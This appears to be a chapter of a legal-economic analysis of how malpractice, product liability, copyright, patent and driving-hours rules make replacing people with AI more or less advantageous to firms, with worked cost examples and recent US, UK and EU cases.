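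In the second hospital, the software reads the scan alone and reports nothing wrong. No radiologist was careless, and the hospital is not vicariously liable for the software because software is not an employee. The patient can claim that the hospital itself was careless in choosing or monitoring the system, but a hospital that bought a well-tested product has a good defense. Her claim against the maker is stronger than in the first hospital, because no doctor checked the software's reading. She would still have to persuade a court that the software is a product and that missing the bleed shows a defect, even though good systems also miss some bleeds.

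Replacing the radiologist with software ends her job and her legal risk. The hospital gains and the software's maker loses. Suppose an injury costs the patient $500,000. If the patient has a 60% chance of proving the radiologist negligent, the first hospital's expected cost is $300,000. If the patient has only a 10% chance of proving the second hospital careless, its expected cost is $50,000. Removing the radiologist therefore saves $250,000 per injury, even if the software misses as many bleeds as she did. With one such injury every ten years, *T*, the autonomy advantage, is $25,000 a year, well above the reviewer's $10,000 margin in the earlier example.

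The maker may take back much of the hospital's saving by raising its price. If the patient has a 40% chance of proving the software defective, the maker's expected cost is $200,000, which it will try to recover. If it recovers all of it, the hospital's saving falls to $50,000 per injury, or $5,000 a year, and keeping the reviewer is worthwhile again. The remaining $50,000 comes from the patient, whose expected compensation has fallen from $300,000 to $250,000.

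The hospital gains less if the radiologist was an independent contractor, as many doctors in American hospitals are, because it was often not liable for her mistakes. The patient is worst off when the maker can't be held liable either. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks state-law claims about the safety of a medical device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. Few AI devices have gone through that review.

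Makers and hospitals therefore want different things. A doctor's presence helps a maker argue that its software only gave advice, and Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* suggests describing AI tools in marketing and training as an adjunct to medical judgement, not a replacement for it. Digital Diagnostics, whose software diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image, instead carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. That makes autonomous software easier to sell, because the hospital does not have to guess what a court would decide.

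### How malpractice law could push doctors aside

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) warns that malpractice law will make doctors defer to AI and could eventually drive them out of diagnosis. The paper assumes that software will one day diagnose some conditions measurably better than specialists do, and argues that once the evidence is clear, a hospital that relies on people alone will fall below the standard of care. It compares the software to MRI scanners, which cost up to $3 million each. Failing to use one is often malpractice because the cost per patient is low. Hospitals would have to adopt the software soonest in states where courts judge care by what is reasonable, and could wait until most of the profession had switched in states where following custom is still a defence.

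From then on, a doctor who follows the software meets the standard of care even when the software is wrong, unless its diagnosis is absurd. If she overrules it, she is substituting her own judgement for a method with a better record. If the software was right and the patient is harmed, its answer is evidence against her.

At first, a hospital pays for both the software and the doctors who check it. To recover the expense, it gives each doctor more cases, until she can catch only obvious mistakes, though her liability stays the same. Eventually the doctors rebel, their insurance premiums consume part of the savings, or the hospital removes them. Students avoid the specialty because it has few jobs, and the profession gradually loses the skill.

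The paper focuses less on radiologists' jobs than on the risk to medical knowledge. Software learns from past diagnoses and their outcomes. If nearly all new diagnoses come from software, it will be learning from its own decisions. A consistent mistake may then never produce the data that would expose it, and perhaps no one would know that a better treatment existed.

Malpractice law affects both sides of the deployer's calculation. The risk of a lawsuit over an override adds to *T*, because it arises only if a doctor takes part. If the doctor responds by never overriding the software, she also catches fewer errors, which lowers *V*, the value of her work to the hospital. Froomkin and colleagues accept that cheap software could have the same effect even without legal pressure.

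They propose defining the standard of care as software plus meaningful review by a physician. A hospital could not then defend a machine-only diagnosis by citing the machine's accuracy. A doctor who overruled the software would not automatically be negligent, but she would have to justify her decision on the facts. They prefer this to protecting every override short of gross negligence, because they expect such protection would lead doctors to reject too many correct diagnoses. They also consider taxing the software to fund a small corps of radiologists who would audit it and create new training data.

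The paper describes its own solution as expensive and acknowledges that it may make care unaffordable for some patients. The solution may also fail to protect medical knowledge, because a doctor's override helps train better software only when the doctor is right. The paper leaves courts to decide what "meaningful" requires, which is hard when there is little evidence of how closely a reviewer paid attention.

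### Whether the standard of care is shifting

Also in 2019, the health-law scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen described the law at the time in nearly the opposite way. Malpractice law protects doctors who provide customary treatment. A doctor who follows software's advice to give an unusual dose risks liability if the patient is harmed, but one who gives the usual dose is generally safe even if the software was right. Doctors therefore have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Many states also protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of the profession, so those who ignore AI could stay protected long after most of their colleagues adopt it.

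That protection may be weakening. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. According to Medical Economics (2025), the restatement moves away from strict reliance on custom and towards reasonable care, which makes it harder for physicians to justify ignoring a better tool because their colleagues ignore it too. Gerke thinks the legal standard may already be moving faster than most physicians realise (Physicians Practice, 2026). But by mid-2024 no American court had directly decided how AI changes the standard of care.

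Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, provided that opinion has a logical basis. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that better average results cannot create a duty to use AI under this test. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the one being sued, and it may do worse with types of patient that were rare in its training data. A duty would arise only after regulators had approved the tool, a clinical guidance body such as NICE had endorsed it, and doctors had enough information about its data and limits. Even then, a doctor would have to follow a particular result only if she could understand it in clinical terms.

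These conditions would slow but not stop the process that Froomkin and colleagues describe. Once a tool meets them, Berz would require a doctor who departs from it to give a better reason than unease. NICE has already issued guidance on AI software for stroke.

Berz also gives hospitals a reason to think they could be held liable for an error no one can explain. English courts can draw conclusions against a defendant who failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required, so the Court of Appeal viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. A hospital that removes its radiologist loses the witness who could explain the decision, which makes the software's logs more important. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep such logs for at least six months.

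Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overruling AI already carries legal risk, even though no court has yet made AI the standard of care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a test in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case involving a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50% when AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when AI had found it. When AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often it wrongly reports that a scan is clear reduced the share siding with the patient to about a third.

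In a later experiment by members of the same team, 282 people judged a radiologist who had wrongly rejected the AI's warning of a bleed. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. A hospital can thus protect its radiologists by having them read scans both before and after seeing the AI's results, but the extra reading makes each radiologist more expensive to keep.

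In another experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and the patient was harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 1,202 Americans and added 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. All three groups judged rejection more harshly than acceptance when the AI recommended the standard dose of chemotherapy. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, they found the two choices about equally reasonable, which seems at first to show that doctors may safely ignore unusual advice.

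However, a doctor who rejects a standard dose recommended by the AI departs from both the AI and customary care. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when it had not. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, more than the 0.29 points from following custom. German laypeople gave the AI's agreement less weight, particularly for the nonstandard dose.

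Participants in these studies responded to short written cases without hearing opposing experts or deliberating as a jury, and most real claims settle. The cases in all four studies also involved a doctor. The studies show that the doctor's position worsens when she disagrees with the software, but not what jurors would award against a hospital when no doctor was involved.

### When the machine faces the stricter rule

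The law can also penalise autonomy. In BRINK's *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?*, the legal scholar Ryan Abbott points out that a driver who causes a crash pays only if a reasonable driver would have avoided it, whereas a driverless car is a commercial product, so stricter product liability rules generally apply.

Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance and are negligent in 60 of those cases. They or their insurers pay for those 60. A driverless fleet that injures 80 people over the same distance is safer, but under fully strict liability it pays for all 80. The fleet has to reduce injuries by more than 40% before it pays less than the drivers did. With a smaller reduction, *T* is negative and the rule favours human drivers, although they injure more people.

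Abbott also suggests that once machines are clearly safer, people could still drive but would be liable for any accident that a self-driving car would have avoided. The penalty would then fall on using a person rather than a machine, and he would extend the idea to medicine and law. Froomkin and colleagues fear a similar shift, but Abbott welcomes it.

His account fits driverless taxis better than hospital software. A company like Waymo both makes and deploys its taxis, so strict liability falls on the firm that decided to do without a driver. In the hospital example, the maker faces the stricter rule, while the hospital, which decides to do without a person, escapes vicarious liability. The hospital bears the penalty only through the software's price. That penalty may also be small in the United States, because design claims resemble negligence claims and courts may not treat the software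 as a product.

The second of those doubts is about to disappear in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, defines software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and older ones stay under the 1985 directive. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* highlights a presumption that helps victims who cannot explain how a complex system harmed them. To benefit from it, the victim must show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is at least likely. The maker can then rebut the presumption with evidence such as logs.

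Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and lost data, but not for being wrongly refused a loan by an AI system. It also places little liability on deployers. The companion AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. An injured patient will therefore be able to sue the maker more easily, but a hospital without a radiologist will keep its advantage unless the maker charges for the added risk.

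### What the economic models recommend

Economists ask which division of liability would lead everyone to take sensible precautions. In *Liability for Robots II*, Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi (2022) propose that operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and that the manufacturer pays for the rest. Operators then have a reason to be careful, and manufacturers have a reason to invest in safety because they pay for accidents that careful use doesn't prevent. Safer robots become cheaper relative to dangerous ones, which encourages buyers to choose the safer ones. A deployer would gain little by removing the operator under this rule, because the manufacturer would take over the cost of accidents and include it in the robot's price.

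That depends on buyers and courts judging care correctly. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) models a user who trusts an algorithm too much. A manufacturer chooses its software's accuracy and price, and the user decides whether to buy it and how hard to think about each case. For example, the software might predict whether a patient has cancer, while the user works out whether an intensive treatment would help. A mistake harms a third party.

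If the user judges the software's accuracy correctly, the best rule in the model is for her to pay for all the harm. She will pay less for unreliable software, so the manufacturer has a reason to improve it. Overconfidence weakens this incentive. Suppose the software causes a $100,000 loss in 5% of cases but the user believes the figure is 1%. She lowers the price she will pay by only $1,000, although the true expected loss is $5,000. Making the manufacturer liable for half the harm costs it an average of $2,500 per case, whatever she believes. In the model, sharing liability this way usually brings accuracy closer to the best level, and under some conditions it also makes the user think harder.

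The model covers only software that advises a person, so it cannot show when a firm should remove that person. But it exposes a weakness in the remedy that Froomkin and colleagues propose. A court can see that a doctor opened the scan and signed the report, but not how hard she thought about it. Oytana and Obidzinski conclude that a negligence rule cannot govern this kind of effort. Htin adds that if a hospital buys software because it detects patterns invisible to people, no amount of effort would let a doctor verify the result. The burden *B* in Hand's formula then becomes practically infinite, and failing to check may not be negligent at all. Htin would instead judge deployers on what they can control, such as interface design and the training reviewers receive on the system's failures.

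### Drivers who are not driving

Under a 2018 British act, the insurer of a self-driving car that causes an accident must compensate the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to work out whether the driver or the software was at fault, so in this respect leaving the driving to the car does not affect her claim.

Criminal law gives the person in the seat more protection. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone in the vehicle who could take control but is not doing so while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that primary responsibility passes to the company behind the authorised system, such as the manufacturer.

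The immunity ends if the car prompts the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, a badly parked car that she chooses to leave, or use of the feature outside its permitted conditions after she has deliberately tampered with the equipment. It covers only the manner of driving, so it does not excuse being unfit to drive. The user must also prove that she was a user-in-charge at the time.

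This rule rewards giving up control but still requires a person in the car. If that person sees danger and takes the wheel, she becomes an ordinary driver again. The Act still protects her from the consequences of what the car did earlier, but only if she then drives as carefully as a competent driver would. A user who is unsure whether to intervene may find it legally safer to do nothing, like the doctor who hesitates to overrule the software.

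Without such a rule, the person in the driver's seat can be held responsible for what the machine does. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, as Htin recounts. The British immunity would not have protected the driver, because it covers only authorised features, not prototypes under test.

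It does not yet protect ordinary motorists either. The regulations that took effect on May 15, 2026 brought in a different part of the act, on permits for automated passenger services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. In a call for evidence that opened in December 2025, the government was still asking how the rules for users-in-charge and takeover requests should work, as Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) note in *Regulating the future*. The government aims to have the full framework in place in the second half of 2027, according to Weightmans. Until then, a driver who trusts a car's driver-assistance system remains responsible for what it does. New restrictions on marketing such systems as self-driving take effect on January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

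Autonomy gave Waymo an advantage under California's traffic ticket rules only where the rule required a human driver. Police could not ticket the company for an illegal U-turn, but San Francisco had no trouble finding it and making it pay for illegal parking. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, with fines of $957,008, or about $115 each.

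Assembly Bill 1777, the law behind California's new notices of noncompliance, requires the company to forward each notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company cannot fix the problem, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The department has been willing to take severe measures, though not necessarily because of such notices. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The order covered Waymo's whole fleet, whereas revoking a taxi driver's licence for dangerous driving takes only one car off the road.

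## Copyright and patents: machine reading, machine writing and human authors

A company can infringe copyright even if no one was careless or meant to infringe. Copyright law still gives firms a legal reason to have software do their reading and people do their writing. American courts have often let computers copy material without a licence when people would have needed one. A picture has copyright in the United States if a person draws it, but not if a machine makes it alone.

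### How computers became the favoured readers

Reading a book does not infringe copyright, but a computer has to copy a text to process it, and copying can infringe. In the United States the copier's main defence is *fair use*. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. They are more likely to find a use fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose.

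In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2015), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued that fair use had split copyright into one law for human readers and another for robots, by which he meant any computer program. Courts closely examined copying for human readers, in case it took customers from the copyright owner, but readily excused copying when only computers would read the copies. He thought the individual rulings were sound but their combined effect was odd, because a scholar could analyse a million books by computer for free but had to pay full price to read a few closely.

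The line of cases begins with *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade copied three Sega games to learn how they communicated with Sega's console, so that its own games would run on the console. It did not pass Sega's creative work on to its customers. The Ninth Circuit excused the copying because Accolade needed it to reach functional details that copyright does not protect.

Later courts applied similar reasoning to copying in bulk. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the court allowed Google to copy millions of images for its search engine because the small versions it displayed served as pointers to the originals. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the court allowed the plagiarism checker Turnitin to keep students' essays, and mentioned that Turnitin's employees did not read them. Grimmelmann objects that if checking for plagiarism is transformative, it should not matter whether computers or employees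 do it. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool that showed only snippets. The court's concern was how much text reached the public as a competing substitute, not how much the computer copied.

Two broadcasting cases show the contrast most clearly. In 1998 the Second Circuit held that a service infringed copyright by letting subscribers listen to distant radio stations over the telephone. TVEyes recorded more than a thousand television and radio stations around the clock and made them searchable, which a trial court found to be fair use in 2014. But TVEyes lost on appeal in 2018 over a feature that let clients watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News, the plaintiff, did not challenge the searchable database on appeal. The ruling fits Grimmelmann's division between machine and human audiences, but it also shows that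 large-scale copying does not protect a service whose customers watch the copies.

The courts in these cases may instead care about whether a copy replaces a sale, which a computer's copy usually doesn't. Grimmelmann's examples include law firms that copied journal articles for patent applications. People read those copies, and the firms still generally won. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* recounts a more recent case, *ASTM v. UpCodes* (2026), in which the Third Circuit held that a website was probably making fair use of technical standards it republished word for word, because building codes had made them part of the law. If replaced sales are what count, a firm gains only by replacing people who would otherwise have needed copies, not by dismissing a person who merely supervises the computer.

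### The AI training cases

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled in copyright cases about language models. One held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning purchased copies to create a digital library. Keeping pirated copies in that library was not fair use, as Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

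In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence. He thought training without permission would usually be unlawful, because a model could flood the market with competing books. Contreras (2026), a law professor, attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering". The judge's theory reverses the advantage Grimmelmann described. A developer whose model learns from other people's books and then competes with them would need a licence, whereas a novelist who does the same owes only the purchase price.

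The first appeals court to rule on AI training also ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court judgments. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries that its editors write for each judgment. ROSS's customers saw only passages from the judgments, which nobody owns. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) nevertheless upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

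ROSS should have won under a simple version of Grimmelmann's rule, because no customer read the copied text. The Third Circuit focused instead on what the product was for. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. *Sega* did not help ROSS, which could have written its questions from about ten million free judgments but used the headnotes because that was easier.

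*ROSS* is an imperfect test of machine reading because people read the headnotes to write the memos. The court also stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases. The ruling's main lesson for deployers is that putting a model between the copying and the product does not give the copying a new purpose.

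The US government takes a view much closer to the one Grimmelmann attributed to the courts. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on September 1 in litigation against OpenAI, argues that courts should judge training separately from the model's later output. On this view, training cannot replace a sale because it shows nothing to the public. A publisher can sue if a model reproduces its article, but copyright recognises no harm from output that competes with the article without copying its wording.

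The statement supports this with the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department argues that if *Kadrey* were right, she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published. The comparison is a good argument for treating a model no worse than a human student, but not for treating it better. A model can also produce books far faster than Didion or any other person, which is what worried the judge in *Kadrey*.

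The department adds that requiring licences would reduce competition among developers because only the largest companies could afford them. It acknowledges that publishers can still sell access to paywalled and real-time material. The court does not have to follow the statement. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Judge Sidney Stein in New York accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and experts in November 2026 and had not yet decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use.

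Those briefs disagree on whether publishers have lost a market they were entitled to. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that internet-scale licensing is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026) replies that a robust market for training licences already exists. If courts accept that such a market exists and count its loss as harm, machine reading will cost more.

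### Europe's exceptions for mining

EU law has no fair use doctrine, as The Next Web reports in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (2026), and in principle its copyright rules cover copies made by machines. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Danish monitoring service could infringe copyright by automatically storing and printing extracts of only eleven words. By contrast, in a 2014 case about customers of the news-monitoring company Meltwater, the court held that people reading articles in a browser needed no permission for the temporary copies on their screens.

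A 2019 directive permits text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to produce information such as patterns and trends. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine anything they can lawfully access if the purpose is scientific research, and contracts cannot override this right. Anyone else with lawful access may also mine, unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right. For material published online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

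This opt-out applies to software but not to human readers. If a publisher puts its articles online for free and reserves its mining rights, a person can read them all without a licence, but a commercial firm's program may not copy them for analysis, so the autonomy advantage, *T*, is negative. The AI Act also requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting these reservations, even if they train elsewhere. The exception has limits even when nobody has opted out. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), a Munich court held that the exception did not cover song lyrics that a model had memorised.

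### Ten thousand articles, read twice

Suppose two consultancies want to collect the battery prices reported in 10,000 trade-journal articles. The first uses analysts, who need 15 minutes per article. At $40 an hour, their 2,500 hours cost $100,000. The second uses an existing AI model and saves those wages. If the articles are free online and the publishers have not restricted mining, probably neither firm needs a licence, so copyright law does not add to the second firm's advantage.

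Suppose the articles are behind a paywall, and each firm pays $20,000 for a subscription. The analysts also want copies for their files, on average two per article. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit held that an oil company's researchers could not photocopy journal articles for their files without paying, partly because a clearing house sold licences. At $3 a copy, the first firm owes $60,000. The second firm's copies stay on a server, where a program extracts the facts, which copyright does not protect. American courts would probably call that fair use, although the training rulings do not directly cover it. *T* is then $60,000.

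The publisher can take this advantage away. Many subscription contracts forbid automated extraction, and fair use usually doesn't excuse a firm that has agreed to such a term. If the publisher charges $50,000 to permit extraction, *T* falls to $10,000. The first firm could also save the $60,000 by having its analysts read on screen and take notes, which would make *T* negative.

| Situation | People read | A model reads |
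|---|---|---|
| Free online | No licence | US: probably no licence. EU: no licence unless the owner has reserved mining rights |
| Behind a paywall | Subscription | Subscription, often with separate permission for automated use |
| Extra copies for internal files | Licence often needed | US: probably none if only software uses them. EU: the firm may keep copies only as long as mining requires |
| Copies from a pirate site | Downloading infringes | Keeping a pirated library infringes, even if training is fair |
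| Used to build a rival product | Free to use the facts and ideas | Licence may be needed, as in *ROSS*, even if customers never see the text |

The advantage Grimmelmann identified is therefore real but narrow. It is largest when people would need many copies, the software needs only facts or patterns, and the firm has lawful access and no contract that forbids mining. A firm whose model gives employees the full text of each article is again supplying human readers, so it would face the same problem as Texaco.

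### Automated takedowns

Copyright owners mostly use software to find infringing uploads, then ask websites to remove them. In the United States, an owner that sends a false takedown notice is liable only if it knowingly misrepresented something important. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), a case about a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the Ninth Circuit held that the sender must consider fair use before sending a notice. But the sender needs only an honest belief that the upload infringes, even if that belief is unreasonable.

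Grimmelmann argues that this makes careful human review risky, because a reviewer may learn that a notice is false. The safest method is to let software flag material broadly and have a person glance at the results. Such systems have mistaken a professor named Peter Usher for the singer Usher and identified laser printers as infringers. In litigation between film studios and the file-hosting site Hotfile, one studio had sent notices without anyone checking file names. The court declined to decide whether the studio had a duty to use human reviewers, because there was evidence that the studio had knowingly targeted files it had no right to remove.

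The rule in *Lenz* may favour senders of takedown notices who use a token human reviewer over those who use none. In 2016 the court deleted a passage from its original opinion saying that algorithms seemed a good-faith way to process large numbers of files. A sender that relies entirely on software therefore cannot be certain that it has "considered" fair use, while a quick look by an employee gives it some evidence to show a court.

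US law gives little support to a related claim, that websites automate removals partly because human reviewers would raise users' expectations. Nobody expects a program that matches sound recordings to recognise a parody, but users may expect an employee who has watched their video to consider fair use. The law does not require a website to assess fair use before it acts on a valid notice, and generally protects it from the uploader's claims if it removes material in good faith. The website takes more risk if an employee leaves a video up as fair use, because the employee may be wrong.

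The number of claims explains more. YouTube's first copyright transparency report counted about 722 million claims by Content ID, its automated matching system, in the first half of 2021. Checking each claim for one minute would have required about 12,000 full-time workers, so YouTube would have automated the work even if *T* were zero. Expectations may matter more for disputes. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of claims, and about 60% of those disputes ended in their favour. YouTube sends a dispute first to the copyright owner, which spares its staff from judging fair use. The EU's 2019 directive instead requires large sharing platforms to provide human review when users complain about removals.

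### Works with no human author

American copyright law rewards keeping a person involved when a machine does the writing. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture and named his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. It noted that the act measures a copyright's length by the author's life and lets heirs inherit rights, neither of which makes sense for a machine. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

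Scholars had defended that conclusion long before. Grimmelmann cites Pamela Samuelson's 1986 argument that computers need no incentive to create. In 2012 Annemarie Bridy suggested treating a program's output like an employee's work, which legally belongs to the employer. Thaler made a similar argument, but the court held that a work must have a human author even when an employer owns the copyright.

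The ruling does not rule out copyright for work that a person makes with AI's help. The US Copyright Office protects what the person contributes, such as her own text or her arrangement of generated images. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose creator had repeatedly selected and replaced parts of a generated picture. It had earlier refused to register an image for which Jason Allen said he had written at least 624 prompts, because he would not exclude the generated material from his claim. The office considers that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result.

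Directing an AI system therefore does not by itself earn a person copyright. Allen set the goal, checked hundreds of results and could have stopped at any time, but the Copyright Office required him to have determined what appeared in the picture. An editor who arranges generated images, however, can own the copyright in the arrangement without having influenced any of the images.

The rule's value to the deployer depends on whether anyone finds out how the work was made. Suppose a studio can sell a cartoon character for $50,000 with copyright and $20,000 without. If buyers always know who drew it, leaving out the illustrator costs the studio $30,000, so *T* is −$30,000. The studio will then keep her even if her pay exceeds what her work is otherwise worth by almost $30,000. If the studio can hide its use of AI with only a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss falls to $1,500, which gives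 it little reason to keep her and a strong reason not to disclose the AI.

The Copyright Office tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial, and they can lose the registration if they knowingly file a false application. But the Office relies largely on what they report. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works containing such material, though it makes more than 400,000 registrations a year. Some applicants will have used AI only for tasks they need not disclose, such as brainstorming, but the gap suggests that many others don't disclose material they should. The rule probably encourages more human direction when a valuable work might end up in court and its creator keeps a record of her choices. People who make cheap illustrations and marketing copy are more likely to leave the AI material undisclosed.

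### Inventors, British computer-made works and secrets

Patent law also requires a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), another federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an inventor. In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that used a test for joint inventors to decide whether a person had contributed significantly to an invention made with AI. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the joint-inventor test only between people. Someone who works alone with AI qualifies as the inventor if she conceived the invention, meaning that she formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in her mind.

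Requiring a person to conceive the invention could, if read literally, be stricter than requiring a significant contribution. If a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the model supplies the full structure, she may have contributed significantly without conceiving the molecule. In practice, the patent office presumes that the named inventors are correct and does not normally ask how they used AI. The difficult questions come later, when a competitor tries to invalidate the patent and demands the laboratory records. A drug company therefore has good reason to document its chemists' thinking, more than the owner of a minor patent that nobody will challenge.

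Britain has had a different copyright rule since 1988. If a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work with no human author, the law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it as the author. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, compared with 70 years after the author's death for ordinary works. The studio in the example would lose little by leaving out its illustrator, and would have no need to hide that it had done so.

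The British rule may offer less than it seems to. Courts have rarely applied it, and they now usually ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to show when it has no human author. The government consulted on abolishing the rule in December 2024, and its March 2026 report on copyright and AI favoured removing it while still protecting works that people make with AI's help. Abolishing it would require legislation. On patents, Britain already agrees with the United States, because the UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that an inventor must be a person.

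Firms can avoid the question of authorship by keeping their results private. American law protects a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection does not depend on who created it. A company whose AI agents write software that runs only on its own servers may have little need for copyright, and one whose model improves a factory process may prefer secrecy to a patent application that must name an inventor. The public then does not get the published description that a patent would have required.

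Secrecy cannot protect novels, films or cartoon characters, which earn money only when people see them, and it works poorly for a product that competitors can buy and take apart. It also does not stop a competitor from making the same discovery independently, which becomes more likely when competing firms can give the same problem to similar models.

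## Labour, driving-hours and licensing rules that apply only to people

Copyright and patent law can make human workers more valuable, because a machine cannot be an author or an inventor, but labour law more often makes them more expensive. It limits working hours, sets minimum pay and gives workers rights if their employer dismisses them, and none of this applies to software. Licensing law restricts who may do certain jobs, and a few licensing rules are now less strict for software than for people.

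### A thousand miles without a rest

US federal rules let a truck driver drive for up to 11 hours, with a 30-minute break after eight, before a mandatory 10-hour rest. In February 2026 Aurora Innovation, which develops and runs self-driving freight trucks, announced a driverless route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Aurora Adds 1,000-Mile Driverless Run from Fort Worth to Phoenix* (2026) pointed out that one driver cannot legally cover that distance without the 10-hour rest.

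At an average of 67 miles an hour, the trip takes about 15 hours. A driver working alone would drive for eight hours, take her break, drive for three more, rest for 10 and then drive the last four:

8 + 0.5 + 3 + 10 + 4 = 25.5 hours.

The driverless truck saves 10.5 hours, or about 41% of the journey time. Aurora says its system will cut transit times roughly in half, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026).

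The saving in money may be more modest. Suppose an idle truck and trailer cost the carrier $20 an hour, so that the 10.5 hours cost $210. The carrier could instead have one driver take the truck to El Paso and another take it on to Phoenix, since each leg fits into a single shift. If organising the handover costs $120, the driving-hours rule costs the carrier only $120. *T*, the autonomy advantage, can't exceed the cost of the cheapest legal way to comply. The drive between Dallas and Houston takes about four hours, so the rule doesn't delay individual trips, though it still limits how many one driver can make in a day.

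Driverless trucks would also keep most of this advantage without the rule, because people need sleep and a careful driver would stop somewhere in New Mexico whatever the law required. The law adds to the advantage only by requiring more rest than she would have taken anyway. Making a driverless truck park for 10 hours would equalise the burdens without any benefit.

### The observer and the safety driver

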